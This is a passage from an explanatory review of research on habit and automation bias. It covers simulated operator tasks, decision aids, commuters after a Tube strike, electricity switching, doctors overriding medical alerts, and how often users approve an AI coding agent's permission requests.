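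Legler and colleagues then fitted a model that multiplies a route's expected reward by a count of how often the person has taken it. The count acts as a prior, as in the Bayesian models of habit, and a higher starting count makes the bias towards repetition weaker. If every route starts with a count of 1, a route taken nine times becomes ten times as attractive as an unused route with the same expected reward. If every route starts at 100, nine uses make it only 9 per cent more attractive.

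For the group as a whole, this model predicted choices better than three models without a repetition bias, but it was the best for only 27 of the 70 participants. The other 43 had such a weak bias that the simpler models predicted their choices about as well. Practice may also have made familiar routes easier to plan within six seconds. If so, the count partly measures saved effort.

The experiments by Wagner and colleagues do not support the strong claim in a TU Dresden press release, *Habit-like repetition influences decisions more than previously thought* (2026), that they prove people repeat decisions "regardless of whether these still make sense in the new moment". In most of the comparisons designed to isolate repetition, the options were equally good, so people lost nothing by repeating a choice. One of the older studies does provide some evidence that people repeat choices to their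 disadvantage. They sometimes preferred an option that had brought losses to one that had brought gains, and in every such case they had chosen the losing option more often during training. But the payoffs in these tasks stayed stable, and Wagner and colleagues caution that repetition may matter less when payoffs change.

A tendency to repeat can also be useful. People often repeat their previous answer when judging what they see. *Opposite effects of choice history and evidence history resolve a paradox* points out that this reduces accuracy in most laboratory tasks because each trial is unrelated to the last. Outside the laboratory, surroundings usually change little from one moment to the next, so the previous answer is often still right.

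### Repetition in the search itself

Most of these experiments recorded choices or response times. Their participants had little or nothing to look up, because the experimenters told them what had changed or showed them the results of their choices. Abir, Shadlen and Shohamy (2026) did record search in *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, because their 194 participants had to choose what to examine.

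In each round, participants saw four tables, each with two decks of cards that mixed two colours in different proportions. They had to learn which deck on each table held more of a given colour. On every trial they chose one of two tables and turned over a card there. They earned nothing until a test at the end of the round, so rewards for particular choices could not explain why they went back to a table.

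People generally chose the table they were less certain about, but they also tended to return to whichever of the two they had examined more recently, regardless of how uncertain they were about each. They made these repeat choices faster, and their speed depended less on the difference in uncertainty between the tables. Abir and colleagues suggest that repeating a choice saves deliberation. Repetition did not seem to harm learning, since people who repeated more did slightly better in the test.

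This is repetition without reward, but it does not look much like an established habit. The tendency was weaker when more trials had passed since participants last examined the tables on offer, but a habit should survive such a short gap. Staying with one table may simply have made its cards easier to remember.

Participants also had to turn over a card on every trial, so they could change where they looked but not how much. The Betsch group's 2001 experiment let people choose what to look up after different amounts of practice, but the rewards grew with the practice. An experiment testing whether repetition alone shortens a search would have to vary practice while holding rewards constant, then let people stop looking whenever they liked.

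## Experiments with operators and decision aids

In experiments that imitate technical work, participants can usually stop looking for information whenever they like, and software logs each reading they open. These tasks resemble the job of our wrapping-machine operator more than card games do, because checking takes effort and a wrong choice has simulated consequences. But most participants were students with a few hours' training, so they had little time to form habits.

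### The existing part and its replacement

Müller and Pohl's experiment, in which people specified a part for a wrapping machine, followed up two earlier studies. In the first, by Müller and Urbas in 2020, participants ran a simulated chemical plant. They could change settings such as pressure and temperature, or reconfigure the plant to use a more suitable reactor. They seemed to ignore the other reactor as long as new settings were good enough. How often they switched reactors depended on the cost of changing the settings, not on how that cost compared with the cost of switching. They also decided much faster when they kept the current reactor. A 2024 study by Müller with the same simulated plant suggested that people were least likely to compare the two solutions when the information was hard to combine. But neither study recorded what participants looked at, so the researchers could only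 infer from the choices that people had skipped the search for information.

Müller and Pohl therefore logged the search itself. Their 25 participants each completed 30 trials. To check a part, they had to go through four properties, such as size and material. Each property came in two versions, and each version had four scores to compare with set limits, so a full check covered 32 numbers and took a lot of mental arithmetic.

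The current part could meet every limit, miss a limit on one property (undesirable but allowed), or miss an overall limit, which ruled it out. The replacement always met the limits, but on some trials it could not be built by the delivery date. Participants could see this at the start, without checking anything.

Müller and Pohl set out several rival predictions. If people accept the solution they already have, as some research on automation bias might suggest, they should hardly ever check the replacement. If they want the best part whatever the effort, they should check nearly every time the replacement could be ready. If they satisfice, they should check less often the better the current part is or, in the strictest version, not at all once they know the current part is fine.

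| Current part | Replacement | Checked the replacement | Chose the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruled out | Ready in time | 88% | 72% |
| One minor problem | Ready in time | 58% | 44% |
| No problem | Ready in time | 37% | 26% |
| One minor problem | Too late | 17% | 8% |
| No problem | Too late | 8% | 5% |

Participants checked the replacement on some trials but not others. They checked it less often as the current part improved, which fits satisficing. The strictest version of satisficing does not hold for the group as a whole, because people with a faultless part still checked the replacement on 37 per cent of trials when it could be ready in time, compared with 8 per cent when it could not.

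Müller and Pohl then looked separately at the 14 participants who nearly always began with the current part. When that part was faultless, these people checked the replacement on 12 per cent of trials if it could be ready and on 10 per cent if it could not, as strict satisficing predicts. This is weaker support than it seems, because leaving out people who began with the replacement, and so checked it by definition, was bound to lower the figure, and a sample of 14 could easily miss a modest difference.

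About two-thirds of the participants opened the replacement part first at least once and chose it without looking at the current part. This is hard to explain by attachment to the current part. They seem to have stopped at the first acceptable part, whichever it was, because checking a second one was so tedious.

Some participants also had reasons that the log could not show. One kept checking replacements that would arrive too late, and explained afterwards that a customer will move a deadline to get a much better machine. Others thought building a new part was never worth the trouble, so they had no reason to look at its scores.

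Both parts were equally new to everyone, and no trial affected the next, so these checking rates suggest how little people may search without a habit.

### Missed events and wrong advice in a simulated cockpit

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues studied decision aids in the 1990s, using tasks that resemble flying. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students made eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map.

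Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong instructions for six others. Skitka had told the students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while those without an aid missed 0.18 of them. Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65 per cent, but 2.44 misses in six works out to 59 per cent. On the six occasions when the aid was wrong, students followed it 3.92 times on average, although the correct information was on the same screen.

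Even so, the aided students responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. A student who followed the aid's advice and did nothing without it would have scored 88. Relying on the aid was therefore better than working without one, though checking its advice could have brought a student's score close to 100.

These students underestimated the aid, estimating that it had announced about 81 per cent of events when it had announced 94 per cent. Those who thought it made more mistakes tended to follow it less, and those who felt it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map tended to make more errors. But they answered these questions after the flights, so their errors may have shaped their opinions instead of the reverse.

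In a second experiment, Skitka had 48 students fly alone and 48 pairs fly together. The pairs made as many errors as the individuals. If the errors occurred simply because one person had too much to watch, the pairs would probably have made fewer, although the second student also had 75 multiplication problems to work through. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions made no difference either.

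People who follow wrong advice may have overlooked the gauges, or may have read them and trusted the aid more. To find out which, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario that presented both the advice and the gauge readings, so that nobody could overlook either. After a bang and a smell of smoke, the aircraft's computer advises shutting down engine 1, while the gauges show that engine 2 is failing. The students chose an engine 18 times, and each time Skitka told them how reliable the computer and the gauges were. A choice scored +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, because students mostly followed the more reliable source. A similar scenario about a car's oil pressure averaged −0.01.

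Skitka concludes that people in the flight experiments failed to check the gauges, rather than reading them and discounting what they showed. The scenarios only partly support this, because the students had no joystick to handle and had never received good advice from the computer. The scenarios do suggest that people have no general preference for information from a computer.

### What people opened before accepting a diagnosis

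In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) could see more directly what participants had checked. The participants supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When a fault occurred, such as a leaking valve, they had to find the cause and order the right repair. They also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

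A decision aid proposed a diagnosis for each fault. To check the diagnosis, participants had to click on a tank, a flow meter or a graph, which displayed its reading for ten seconds. The experimenters had worked out which readings a person needed to confirm each diagnosis, so they could calculate what share of those readings each participant opened.

In the first experiment, 42 engineering students worked with one of three versions of the aid and another 14 worked without one. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly over two hours. During that time, students opened an average of 93.5 per cent of the necessary readings, and this share did not fall. But they opened fewer and fewer of the readings that were useful but not necessary.

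The students seem to have learned which readings could change their minds and stopped checking the rest, as the effort account predicts. If they had been developing a habit of confirming the diagnosis as soon as it appeared, they should have started skipping necessary readings too.

Participants checked less thoroughly when the check was harder. They completed 97.6 per cent of the necessary steps when two readings were enough and 93.1 per cent when they needed three or four. For the most complex faults, which also required them to intervene in the system and watch what happened, they completed 91.1 per cent.

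The aid's nineteenth diagnosis was wrong, and 18 of the 42 students ordered the repair it implied. Only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault. Of the 18 who followed the aid, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong.

The time spent on each reading helps to explain this. Students who caught the mistake spent longer than usual, while those who missed it spent the same time as when the aid was right, as if they had noticed nothing odd.

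Professionals make similar mistakes. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots in a simulator who had to deal with ice on the wings or tail. Two aids improved the pilots' decisions when their information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, the pilots did worse than with no aid, often because they followed it even when it conflicted with what they could feel in the aircraft's movements.

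### Three routes to the wrong repair

Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 new students to find out what information students had taken in. They stopped the simulation right after each student's decision about a wrong diagnosis and asked which readings the student had opened and what these had shown. Eleven students had followed the wrong advice, in three different ways.

Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. This is reduced search.

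One student opened all the available information and could report that the readings contradicted the aid, but followed the aid anyway. The student appears to have underweighted the readings, though they could give no clear reason for the decision.

The other four had opened everything but could not correctly report what they had seen. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". It does not quite match any of the three effects on search described earlier. The log shows a complete search, as it would with underweighting, but these people failed to take in the contrary fact at all, rather than giving it too little weight. By comparison, only 4 of the 77 students who caught the aid's mistake failed to recall all the readings.

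Three of the four students said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. Manzey and colleagues attributed this to inattention. The weighting account suggests that a diagnosis people already favour may instead change how they interpret a reading that conflicts with it. Or the students may have forgotten the number and worked out what it should have been from the diagnosis they had just accepted. Asking them while the reading was still on the screen might have shown which explanation was right.

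The first experiment showed something close to one-sided search, which is not among the three routes. For the most complex faults, two readings left two diagnoses possible, and students could tell them apart only by making an intervention. Students with the most automated aid usually opened the readings but often skipped the intervention. They saw evidence that fitted the aid's diagnosis but did not make the test that could have refuted it. However, the intervention was also the most laborious part of the check, so they may have skipped it to avoid the work rather than to protect the diagnosis.

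Moving the material code next to the confirm button would not help an operator who looks at the code without taking it in. That operator might have to type the code before restarting.

### One failure against twenty successes

The second experiment also varied students' earlier experience with the aid. Before the wrong diagnosis, some received five correct diagnoses and others twenty. Half of each group also saw the aid fail once at the beginning. If confirming becomes a habit through repetition, students who had seen twenty correct diagnoses should have followed the wrong one more often.

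A sensible person who had no habit might also check less after twenty successes, because the aid has proved more reliable. Laplace's rule of succession gives a simple estimate of the risk from a short record:

chance that the next diagnosis is wrong = (wrong so far + 1) / (all so far + 2)

This gives 1/7 (14 per cent) after five correct diagnoses and 1/22 (about 5 per cent) after twenty. The table compares these estimates with the results and excludes the practice trials, in which the aid was always right.

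| Record before the final wrong diagnosis | Estimated chance of an error | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 5 correct | 14% | 6 of 22 |
| 20 correct | 5% | 3 of 22 |
| 1 wrong, then 5 correct | 25% | 0 of 22 |
| 1 wrong, then 20 correct | 9% | 2 of 22 |

More correct diagnoses did not lead to more errors. Altogether, 6 of 44 students followed the wrong advice after five correct diagnoses and 5 of 44 after twenty. This is weak evidence against both a habit that grows with each confirmation and the idea that people keep adjusting their checks to the aid's record, because a study with groups this small could easily miss a true rise of ten percentage points. Practice did make a difference in the Betsch group's 2001 experiment, which compared 15 repetitions with 30.

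Seeing the aid fail once had a much clearer effect. Two of the 44 students who had seen it fail followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. Among those who worked through all twenty correct diagnoses, students who had seen a failure opened 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings, and the others opened 92.0 per cent.

These students' trust in the aid fell sharply after the failure and took about twenty correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking stayed thorough even as their trust returned, possibly because the failure had prompted them to adopt a checking routine, which they kept up after the distrust faded. Later trials have deliberately used such failures in training.

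Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared two kinds of failure in another simulated process-control task. Participants worked with an aid that was perfect for several trials and then, without warning, gave either no advice or wrong advice. When the aid gave no advice, participants took longer, but the accuracy of their diagnoses fell only modestly. Wrong advice reduced accuracy far more.

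The cue account can explain why wrong advice led to more errors than no advice. The aid's message triggers the usual key press even when the advice is wrong, but when no message appears, people have to start thinking. However, wrong advice also gives people false information, while missing advice leaves them to make the diagnosis themselves. Even someone using the aid for the first time would probably make more errors with a wrong diagnosis than with none. To isolate the effect of habit, Wickens and colleagues would have needed a group that received wrong advice on the first trial.

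### When advice is hard to check

In most of these experiments, people did several tasks at once, and researchers long regarded this as a main condition for over-reliance. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 of the 890 papers they found and report that automation bias also occurs when people have only one task. That task was typically to make a diagnosis, and the aid's advice was complicated to check.

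In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, participants checked less as complexity increased. Müller and Pohl's participants, who had to do sums, also had low checking rates. Both results are consistent with a link between automation bias and difficult checks, but Müller and Pohl call the evidence for this link limited in a preprint. Lyell and Coiera also warn that studies reported the bias in very different ways, and that few tested whether it was statistically significant against a group without an aid.

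Some experiments are clear exceptions. Müller and Pohl describe a 2019 experiment in which people diagnosed machine faults with an aid that strongly recommended one solution. Participants checked the recommendation thoroughly even when they had little time and a heavy workload. In a 2014 study by Manzey and others, people usually checked whether an alarm was genuine, although this took time from their other tasks. In both studies, failing to check could lead to a clear mistake, such as a wrong diagnosis, whereas Müller and Pohl's own participants could skip the replacement and still make a valid choice.

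Medical software has similarly mixed effects. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that correct alerts prevented a great many prescribing errors, but that participants missed errors the software failed to flag and acted on alerts that were wrong. Complex cases and interruptions were expected to increase these mistakes, but the study found no effect of either.

Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi measured checking in a similar task by the share of time participants spent viewing the relevant information. Participants checked less with the software's help than without it, and when the software was wrong, those who checked less made more errors. The second finding is a correlation, and people who knew less about the drugs might have both checked less and made more prescribing errors.

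Researchers have also begun to log how people check information in AI-assisted hiring. The experiment in *Check the box!* recorded how long participants spent at each level of the information, how often they clicked and how many pages they opened. At one level, participants warned about system errors spent an average of 121 seconds, compared with 234 seconds for a group without the warning, but they clicked slightly more (33 times compared with 28). A claim that people check an AI system more or less than before therefore depends heavily on whether researchers measure time or clicks. Individuals also varied so widely that these averages are a poor guide to any one person's behavior.

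Studies of conversational AI have often measured confidence rather than information search. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* summarises an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without an AI system to consult. With the system, they felt more confident and found the work less demanding, even when they changed a correct answer to a wrong one. In about a third of cases the rise in confidence was unjustified. Greater confidence could lead clinicians to check less, but confidence alone does not show what they looked up.

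### How much of this is habit?

None of these experiments measured habit strength, whether with the Self-Report Habit Index or a test of quick choices. Manzey and colleagues came closest when they varied the number of correct diagnoses, which made no detectable difference. The claim that operators accept an aid's advice out of habit therefore extends findings about travel and card games to a setting where researchers have hardly tested them.

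A rival explanation is that operators come to trust an aid that is right and distrust one that raises false alarms, as doctors may distrust the medical alerts they override. Trust explains why a single failure made students check more, but not why they kept checking after their trust had recovered. A speaker at a National Academies event cited work by Pharmer and colleagues in which trust and reliance were often only weakly related, and warned against using one as a measure of the other.

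*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* links complacency to divided attention, which may also help explain why people with an aid miss faults. The review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and reports that simple practice does not cure it. But competing tasks cannot be the whole cause, because students without an aid had the same joystick to handle, or the same carbon dioxide levels to record, and caught nearly all the faults that aided students missed. Competing tasks may matter mainly because people use an aid as an excuse to look elsewhere. Yet Skitka's aided students were no better with the joystick than the unaided students, so it is unclear whether they used the attention the aid spared them.

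The time lost by checking probably explains more. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Lorenz and others with almost the same life-support task. The aid waited for a fixed interval and then made the repair unless the participant vetoed it, so confirming quickly saved no time. Participants with this aid spent longer checking than those with a less automated one. In Manzey and colleagues' own experiment, a quick confirmation did save time, and the group with the most automated aid ordered repairs after 21 seconds on average, compared with 28 for the other two aided groups. Manzey and colleagues caution that differences in time pressure and practice make the earlier result hard to interpret, but the contrast is consistent with people checking less when they gain something by hurrying.

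Habit best explains why some students opened the readings without noticing that they contradicted the diagnosis. They had practised opening the same few readings for each kind of fault, and they kept doing so at the usual pace. The checking, if anything, had become automatic. Students trying to save effort would have skipped opening the readings too, but the experimenters had told participants to check every diagnosis, so some may have opened them only to comply.

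Habit can be a problem for any plant that trains its operators to follow a fixed checklist. An operator can learn to glance at the material code before every restart and, after a few hundred identical codes, stop reading it.

Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, raised a more basic objection to researchers' use of words such as "complacency". In a 2000 paper with Toshiyuki Inagaki, he argued that rare checking is a fault only if it falls below the best rate for the task. That rate can be low, as in the earlier example of checking every tenth time. An operator who checks a reliable aid at the best rate will still miss an occasional failure, so a miss does not show that the operator was careless.

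Suppose that checking a diagnosis in the life-support task takes 15 seconds and that ordering the wrong repair wastes 100 seconds. Checking then saves time on average only if the chance of an error is above 15 per cent. By Laplace's rule, that chance falls to slightly below 15 per cent after five correct diagnoses and to about 5 per cent after twenty. A student who cared only about time should therefore have stopped checking, but students in both experiments kept opening more than 90 per cent of the necessary readings. In a real capsule, a wrong repair might do much more harm than a 100-second delay.

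People may even check too much. Müller and Pohl cite experiments by Fiedler and colleagues in which participants chose between two stocks after looking at as many past results as they liked. Each look left less time for further choices, and participants looked so often that they earned less overall.

Manzey and colleagues took account of Moray's objection by counting only the readings a person needed to confirm each diagnosis, so they did not fault students who stopped opening the other readings. But the objection is about how often people check, so it does not apply to the 11 students in the first experiment who opened every necessary reading and still ordered the wrong repair.

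## Records of real behaviour

Students in a simulator have only a few hours to form a habit, whereas commuters, householders and doctors have months or years. Transport companies, utilities and hospitals keep records of what these people chose, but seldom of what they looked at before choosing. Researchers have to infer that from events that forced people to look again, from patterns in who switches and who stays, or from how fast people click.

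### A strike that closed the usual station

On 5 and 6 February 2014, a strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) used the strike to test whether commuters had been taking their best route. If they had, they would be expected to return to it when normal service resumed on the 7th.

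Transport for London supplied four weeks of data from electronic travel cards, which record where and when each passenger enters and leaves the network. Larcom and colleagues selected 18,113 people who had travelled in the morning rush on every normal working day and on at least one strike day. They defined each person's usual journey as the pair of stations that person used most often before the strike. On average, people made this journey on about 84 per cent of mornings.

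Some people change their route in any fortnight, so the researchers compared commuters who had changed their usual journey during the strike with those who had not. After the strike, the chance of making the usual journey fell by 1.1 percentage points among those who had kept to it, and by 5.7 points more among those who had changed.

Before the strike, 6,946 people had made exactly the same journey on all ten working days. A week after it ended, the share of them travelling by a different route was 5.4 percentage points higher among those whom the strike had disrupted than among the rest. One commuter had always gone from Richmond to St James's. Both stations closed, so this person went from North Sheen to Waterloo instead, and then kept to that shorter journey. Another alternated between an old route and a new one before settling on the new one.

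The estimate of 5.4 points may be too high, because people who changed their route during the strike may have been more willing to change anyway. Counting only people whose own station closed gives 2.6 points. That figure is probably too low, since it leaves out people who had to change route because a station along the way closed.

The better routes had been there all along, so why had nobody in this group found them? Larcom and colleagues considered whether the effort of looking could explain it. In the rule they used, a sensible person tries a new route whenever

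cost of one trial < expected gain from having tried it

Disrupted commuters, including the many who went back to their old route, saved an average of about 20 seconds each way compared with the others. The researchers valued this saving of 40 seconds a day at about £380 over four years. A commuter following the rule would therefore have had to put the cost of one day's trial above £380, which the researchers found implausible.

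Forty seconds a day adds up to about eleven and a half hours over four years, so their generous figure implies a value of more than £30 an hour. At an average Londoner's take-home pay, the gain would be nearer £140, which is still a lot for a commuter to demand for trying another train once. The more serious weakness is that commuters could not know how much they would gain. Someone who expected nothing from a new route had no reason to try one, and Larcom and colleagues accept that such pessimism may be the cause. In the published version, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017) make the more cautious claim that search costs "alone" are an unlikely explanation.

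As with the operator whose film had quietly improved, nothing prompted these commuters to look for a better option.

But these commuters may have looked for a better route and been misled by the Underground map, which shows how lines connect but distorts the distances between stations. Lasting changes of route were larger among commuters in areas where the map is more distorted, and a person there could study it carefully and still choose a slow route. The travel card records are good evidence that some people had not tried a better route, but weaker evidence that they had never considered one. The records also can't show whether the majority who went back to their old route did so from habit or because it really was best.

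### Moving house

Moving house permanently removes more of the cues for a journey than a two-day strike does. Davis calls a change of home or job an ideal opportunity for changing how people travel. In a 2008 study of university staff by Verplanken, Davis and two colleagues, people who cared about the environment drove to work less if they had recently moved than if they had not. The study was based on the idea that moving makes people reconsider their journey, and that their values then influence their choice more.

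The travel advice trial that Davis describes fits this idea. After people received the advice, how much they drove depended more on whether they felt they ought to drive less. Those with both a strong car habit and a strong sense of obligation were more likely to cut their driving than those with little of either.

A move is a less clean test than the strike, however. The network was the same after the strike as before it, but a move changes people's travel options as well as the cues that prompt their habits. The new home may be closer to work or to a bus stop, and people who dislike driving may have chosen it for that reason.

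### Not looking, or looking and staying

A household that keeps its electricity supplier may never have looked at the alternatives, or may have looked and preferred to stay. Its bills are the same in both cases. In *Power to Choose?*, Hortaçsu, Madanizadeh and Puller (2017) estimated how many households were in each group.

In January 2002, Texas began letting households choose who sold them electricity. Each household started with the "incumbent", a company affiliated with the old utility. The power came through the same wires whichever company sold it, and a public website listed the offers. Switching took about 15 minutes and would have saved an average household around $100 in the first year. Yet more than four years later, the incumbent still had over 60 per cent of the market, and about two-thirds of households had never left it.

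The researchers had monthly records from some 192,000 meters, showing each household's supplier and consumption but not whether anyone there had visited the website. Their model divides each month into two stages. First, a household with supplier k looks at the alternatives with probability λₖ. If it doesn't look, it stays where it is. If it does, it chooses among all the suppliers, including its present one, and picks supplier j with probability Pⱼ. So

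chance of moving from k to j = λₖ × Pⱼ

The records show only moves between suppliers, but these are enough to work out both the probability that a customer looks at the alternatives and the probability that a customer who looks chooses a given supplier. Suppose suppliers A, B and C have 10,000 customers each (the numbers are invented). In one month, 60 of A's customers move to B and 40 to C, while 200 of B's customers move to A and 80 to C. Customers leaving A choose B over C by 3 to 2, and those leaving B choose A over C by 5 to 2. Customers who look therefore choose A, B and C in the proportions 5:3:2, so half of them choose A. Since 100 customers left A, another 100 must have looked and stayed, and the remaining 9,800 did not look.

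Hortaçsu and colleagues used this method to estimate that the incumbent's customers looked at alternatives in only 1.8 per cent of months, or about once every four to five years. This implies that 19 per cent of households had looked at least once within a year, and 61 per cent by April 2006, when the records end.

Those who did look often stayed because they preferred the incumbent. In the model's second stage, a supplier's appeal falls by 0.435 for each cent it charges per kilowatt-hour, and the incumbent gets a bonus of 2.764 − 0.076t, where t is the number of months counted from January 2004. In the first month the bonus is 2.688, which is equivalent to a price difference of 2.688/0.435 = 6.18 cents per kilowatt-hour. A household that looked and used 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would thus have been willing to pay the incumbent about $62 a month more for the same electricity. By April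 2006 this premium had fallen to about $15.

Market analysts suggested to the researchers that customers wrongly thought the incumbent's power was more reliable. If so, the premium may have declined because people were learning that it wasn't. In the terms used earlier, the low rate of looking is reduced search. The premium resembles underweighting, although someone who believes that a cheaper supplier means more power cuts is choosing reasonably, given that false belief.

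The model assumes that people who look weigh every supplier in the same way, whichever one they have now, but the weighting account predicts that they will favour their own. If A's customers who look stay with A three-quarters of the time instead of half, the 100 who left imply that 400 looked. The model still puts the number at 200, so it counts the other 200 as not having looked. The bonus for the incumbent corrects for this only if customers of every supplier think equally well of the incumbent.

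An incumbent customer had about a 1.3 per cent chance of looking in December and 2.3 per cent in July, by the model's estimates, and visits to the website also peaked in summer. Texans use the most electricity in summer, so a household planning ahead would look in spring, but Hortaçsu and colleagues found no sign of this. People looked once a large bill had arrived, which fits the autopilot model, in which a bad result makes people think again.

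Keeping a supplier is probably not a habit, though, because no cue triggers it and it requires no action, whereas a commuter has to walk to the same station every morning. The Texas figures are strong evidence that people go for years without looking at other suppliers and that this costs them money, but the same could happen to someone who had never made a choice repeatedly.

In LSE's *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014), the economist Ben Handel summarises his study of a large employer whose workers chose a health plan when they joined and kept it by default in later years. When the premium for comprehensive cover rose, that year's new employees were much less likely to choose it than those who had joined a year earlier, many of whom already had it. The two groups, each of about 1,500 people, were nearly identical in age and other characteristics,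 so the new employees' choices show what similar people chose when they had no existing plan to keep.

Handel then estimated, allowing for each person's health risk and dislike of risk, that employees lost an average of $2,032 a year by failing to adjust. This is about twenty times the saving available in Texas, so higher stakes did not reliably make people reconsider. But insurance plans are also much harder to compare than prices per kilowatt-hour. The comparison also does not separate people who ignored the new premiums from those who read them and could not face changing.

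### Doctors who dismiss alerts

Hospital software interrupts doctors with alerts about problems such as possible drug interactions, and doctors dismiss most of them. Hospitals have often used the share dismissed, called the override rate, to measure how useless an alert is. Baysari and colleagues (2017) objected in *Alert override as a habitual behavior* that this measure assumes doctors read the alert and judge it irrelevant. They proposed that doctors who get too many alerts start to dismiss them out of habit, cued by the alert and its setting.

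The researchers watched doctors at work and interviewed them. Observation captures behaviour more directly than a log does, because an observer can see whether a doctor pauses over an alert. In an earlier study by the same group, senior doctors read 17 per cent of the alerts they received, while junior doctors read 78 per cent. An unread alert shows reduced search, but the cause may be something other than habit. The researchers did not measure habit strength.

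Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, tried to measure habit from the logs of a Singapore hospital. The hospital had introduced a new alert for patients at risk of infection because they had had a urinary catheter for a long time. The alert prompted the doctor to order the catheter's removal or give a reason for keeping it, but the doctor could also dismiss the alert. Over 20 months, 1,152 doctors received 66,049 of these alerts and dismissed 91 per cent. They dismissed 72.5 per cent of all the alerts in under three seconds and 13 per cent in under one.

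Because the alert was new, every doctor could start with a habit strength, H, of zero. After each alert, H changed by the rule

new H = old H + α·(a − old H)

where a is 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and α sets the speed of learning. This is the same kind of running average as in the laboratory models of repetition bias. With α at 0.05, ten dismissals in a row bring H to 0.40 and fifty bring it to 0.92, and acting on the next alert lowers it only to 0.88.

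Wang and colleagues compared each doctor's responses at different times, so that a generally careless doctor would not distort the result. When H was one standard deviation higher, the odds of dismissing the next alert were 64 to 81 per cent higher. The average response time also fell, from 5.9 seconds at the first alert to 2.4 at the sixtieth. The link between H and dismissal held from interns to senior specialists.

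Ajzen's objection to the travel studies applies here too, since H only summarises past behaviour. A doctor whose patients all need their catheters will have a high H, but will also have good reasons for making the same choice each time.

The alert's design adds another difficulty. After a doctor dismissed the alert, it came back every time that doctor opened the patient's record, until the doctor acted on it. Each doctor saw it about eight times per patient on average. A doctor who had read it properly the first time and decided that the catheter should stay could dismiss the next seven in a second each without missing anything. Dismissals would also tend to come in runs, which could produce some of the association with H even if no habit existed. Wang and colleagues adjusted for the number of alerts each doctor received about each patient, but do not claim to have shown that habit causes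 dismissal.

Override rates elsewhere vary widely. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a 2025 review, cites rates of 49 to 96 per cent for drug-interaction alerts. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (2020) reports that doctors in an emergency department overrode 64 per cent of 102,887 alerts. Trainee specialists there overrode alerts slightly more often than senior staff, the reverse of what the earlier reading rates would suggest, so years in the job are a poor substitute for a measure of habit.

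A high override rate may be appropriate. At one medical centre in the 2025 review, doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and reviewers later judged 92 per cent of them clinically insignificant. Some alerts malfunction. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes one that was meant for staff admitting a patient to hospital but also appeared when an outpatient doctor opened the record.

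Doctors sometimes take an alert into account even when they override it. Baysari (2020) mentions a study in which some overridden alerts still led doctors to discuss the matter with the patient.

Wang and colleagues cite an estimate by Slight and others that American doctors dismissed 57.6 million alerts about harmful drug effects in 2014, about 5.5 million of them wrongly, and that some 196,600 injuries or other adverse drug events followed. On these figures, a doctor who dismissed all those alerts unread would have been right about nine times in ten, which is probably how such a habit starts.

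### Habit and habituation

Researchers often attribute dismissed alerts to "alert fatigue". *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (2018) quotes a definition of alert fatigue as a doctor's declining response to a type of alert after repeated exposure. Psychologists call this kind of decline habituation. For example, people who live beside a railway stop noticing the trains without learning any new behaviour.

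In habit, by contrast, the signal still works, but it triggers the practised response. An operator who has habituated to an alarm no longer hears it, while one who silences it within a second every time has heard it and may be acting from habit. A doctor who must click to clear a pop-up from the screen gets practice at dismissing it, so habituation and habit can develop together.

Habituation can build up from alarms that a colleague deals with, while a habit of dismissing alerts requires people to dismiss them themselves. Comparing people who have received the same number of alerts but dismissed different numbers could therefore help distinguish the two. Wang and colleagues came close to this test, because they adjusted for how many catheter alerts each doctor had received and still found that H predicted dismissal. But doctors dismissed nine alerts in ten, so for most of them the number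 received and the number dismissed were nearly the same.

Other records could reflect either habituation to a warning or a learned habit of closing any box that appears. In two medical centres, doctors overrode 83.3 per cent of drug-allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6 per cent in 2013. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (2020) followed one hospital for 18 months and found that override rates rose more among doctors who received more alerts. The distinction matters mainly for the remedy, since a redesigned warning may regain the attention of someone who has habituated to the old one, but someone with the closing habit may dismiss it too.

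### Approving what an AI agent does

Security warnings on a computer are also meant to make people stop and look, and some users now see dozens or hundreds a day. Many AI coding agents, which are programs that write software and run commands on the user's machine, ask permission before each risky step. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's agent, Claude Code, approve 97 per cent of these requests but reject 39 per cent of the whole plans it presents for approval.

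Anthropic suggests that many users approve commands reflexively. The 97 per cent approval rate does not show this by itself. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a reviewer who caught every dangerous command would still approve 99.9 per cent. People may also reject a plan because they want something else built, not because they have checked it for danger.

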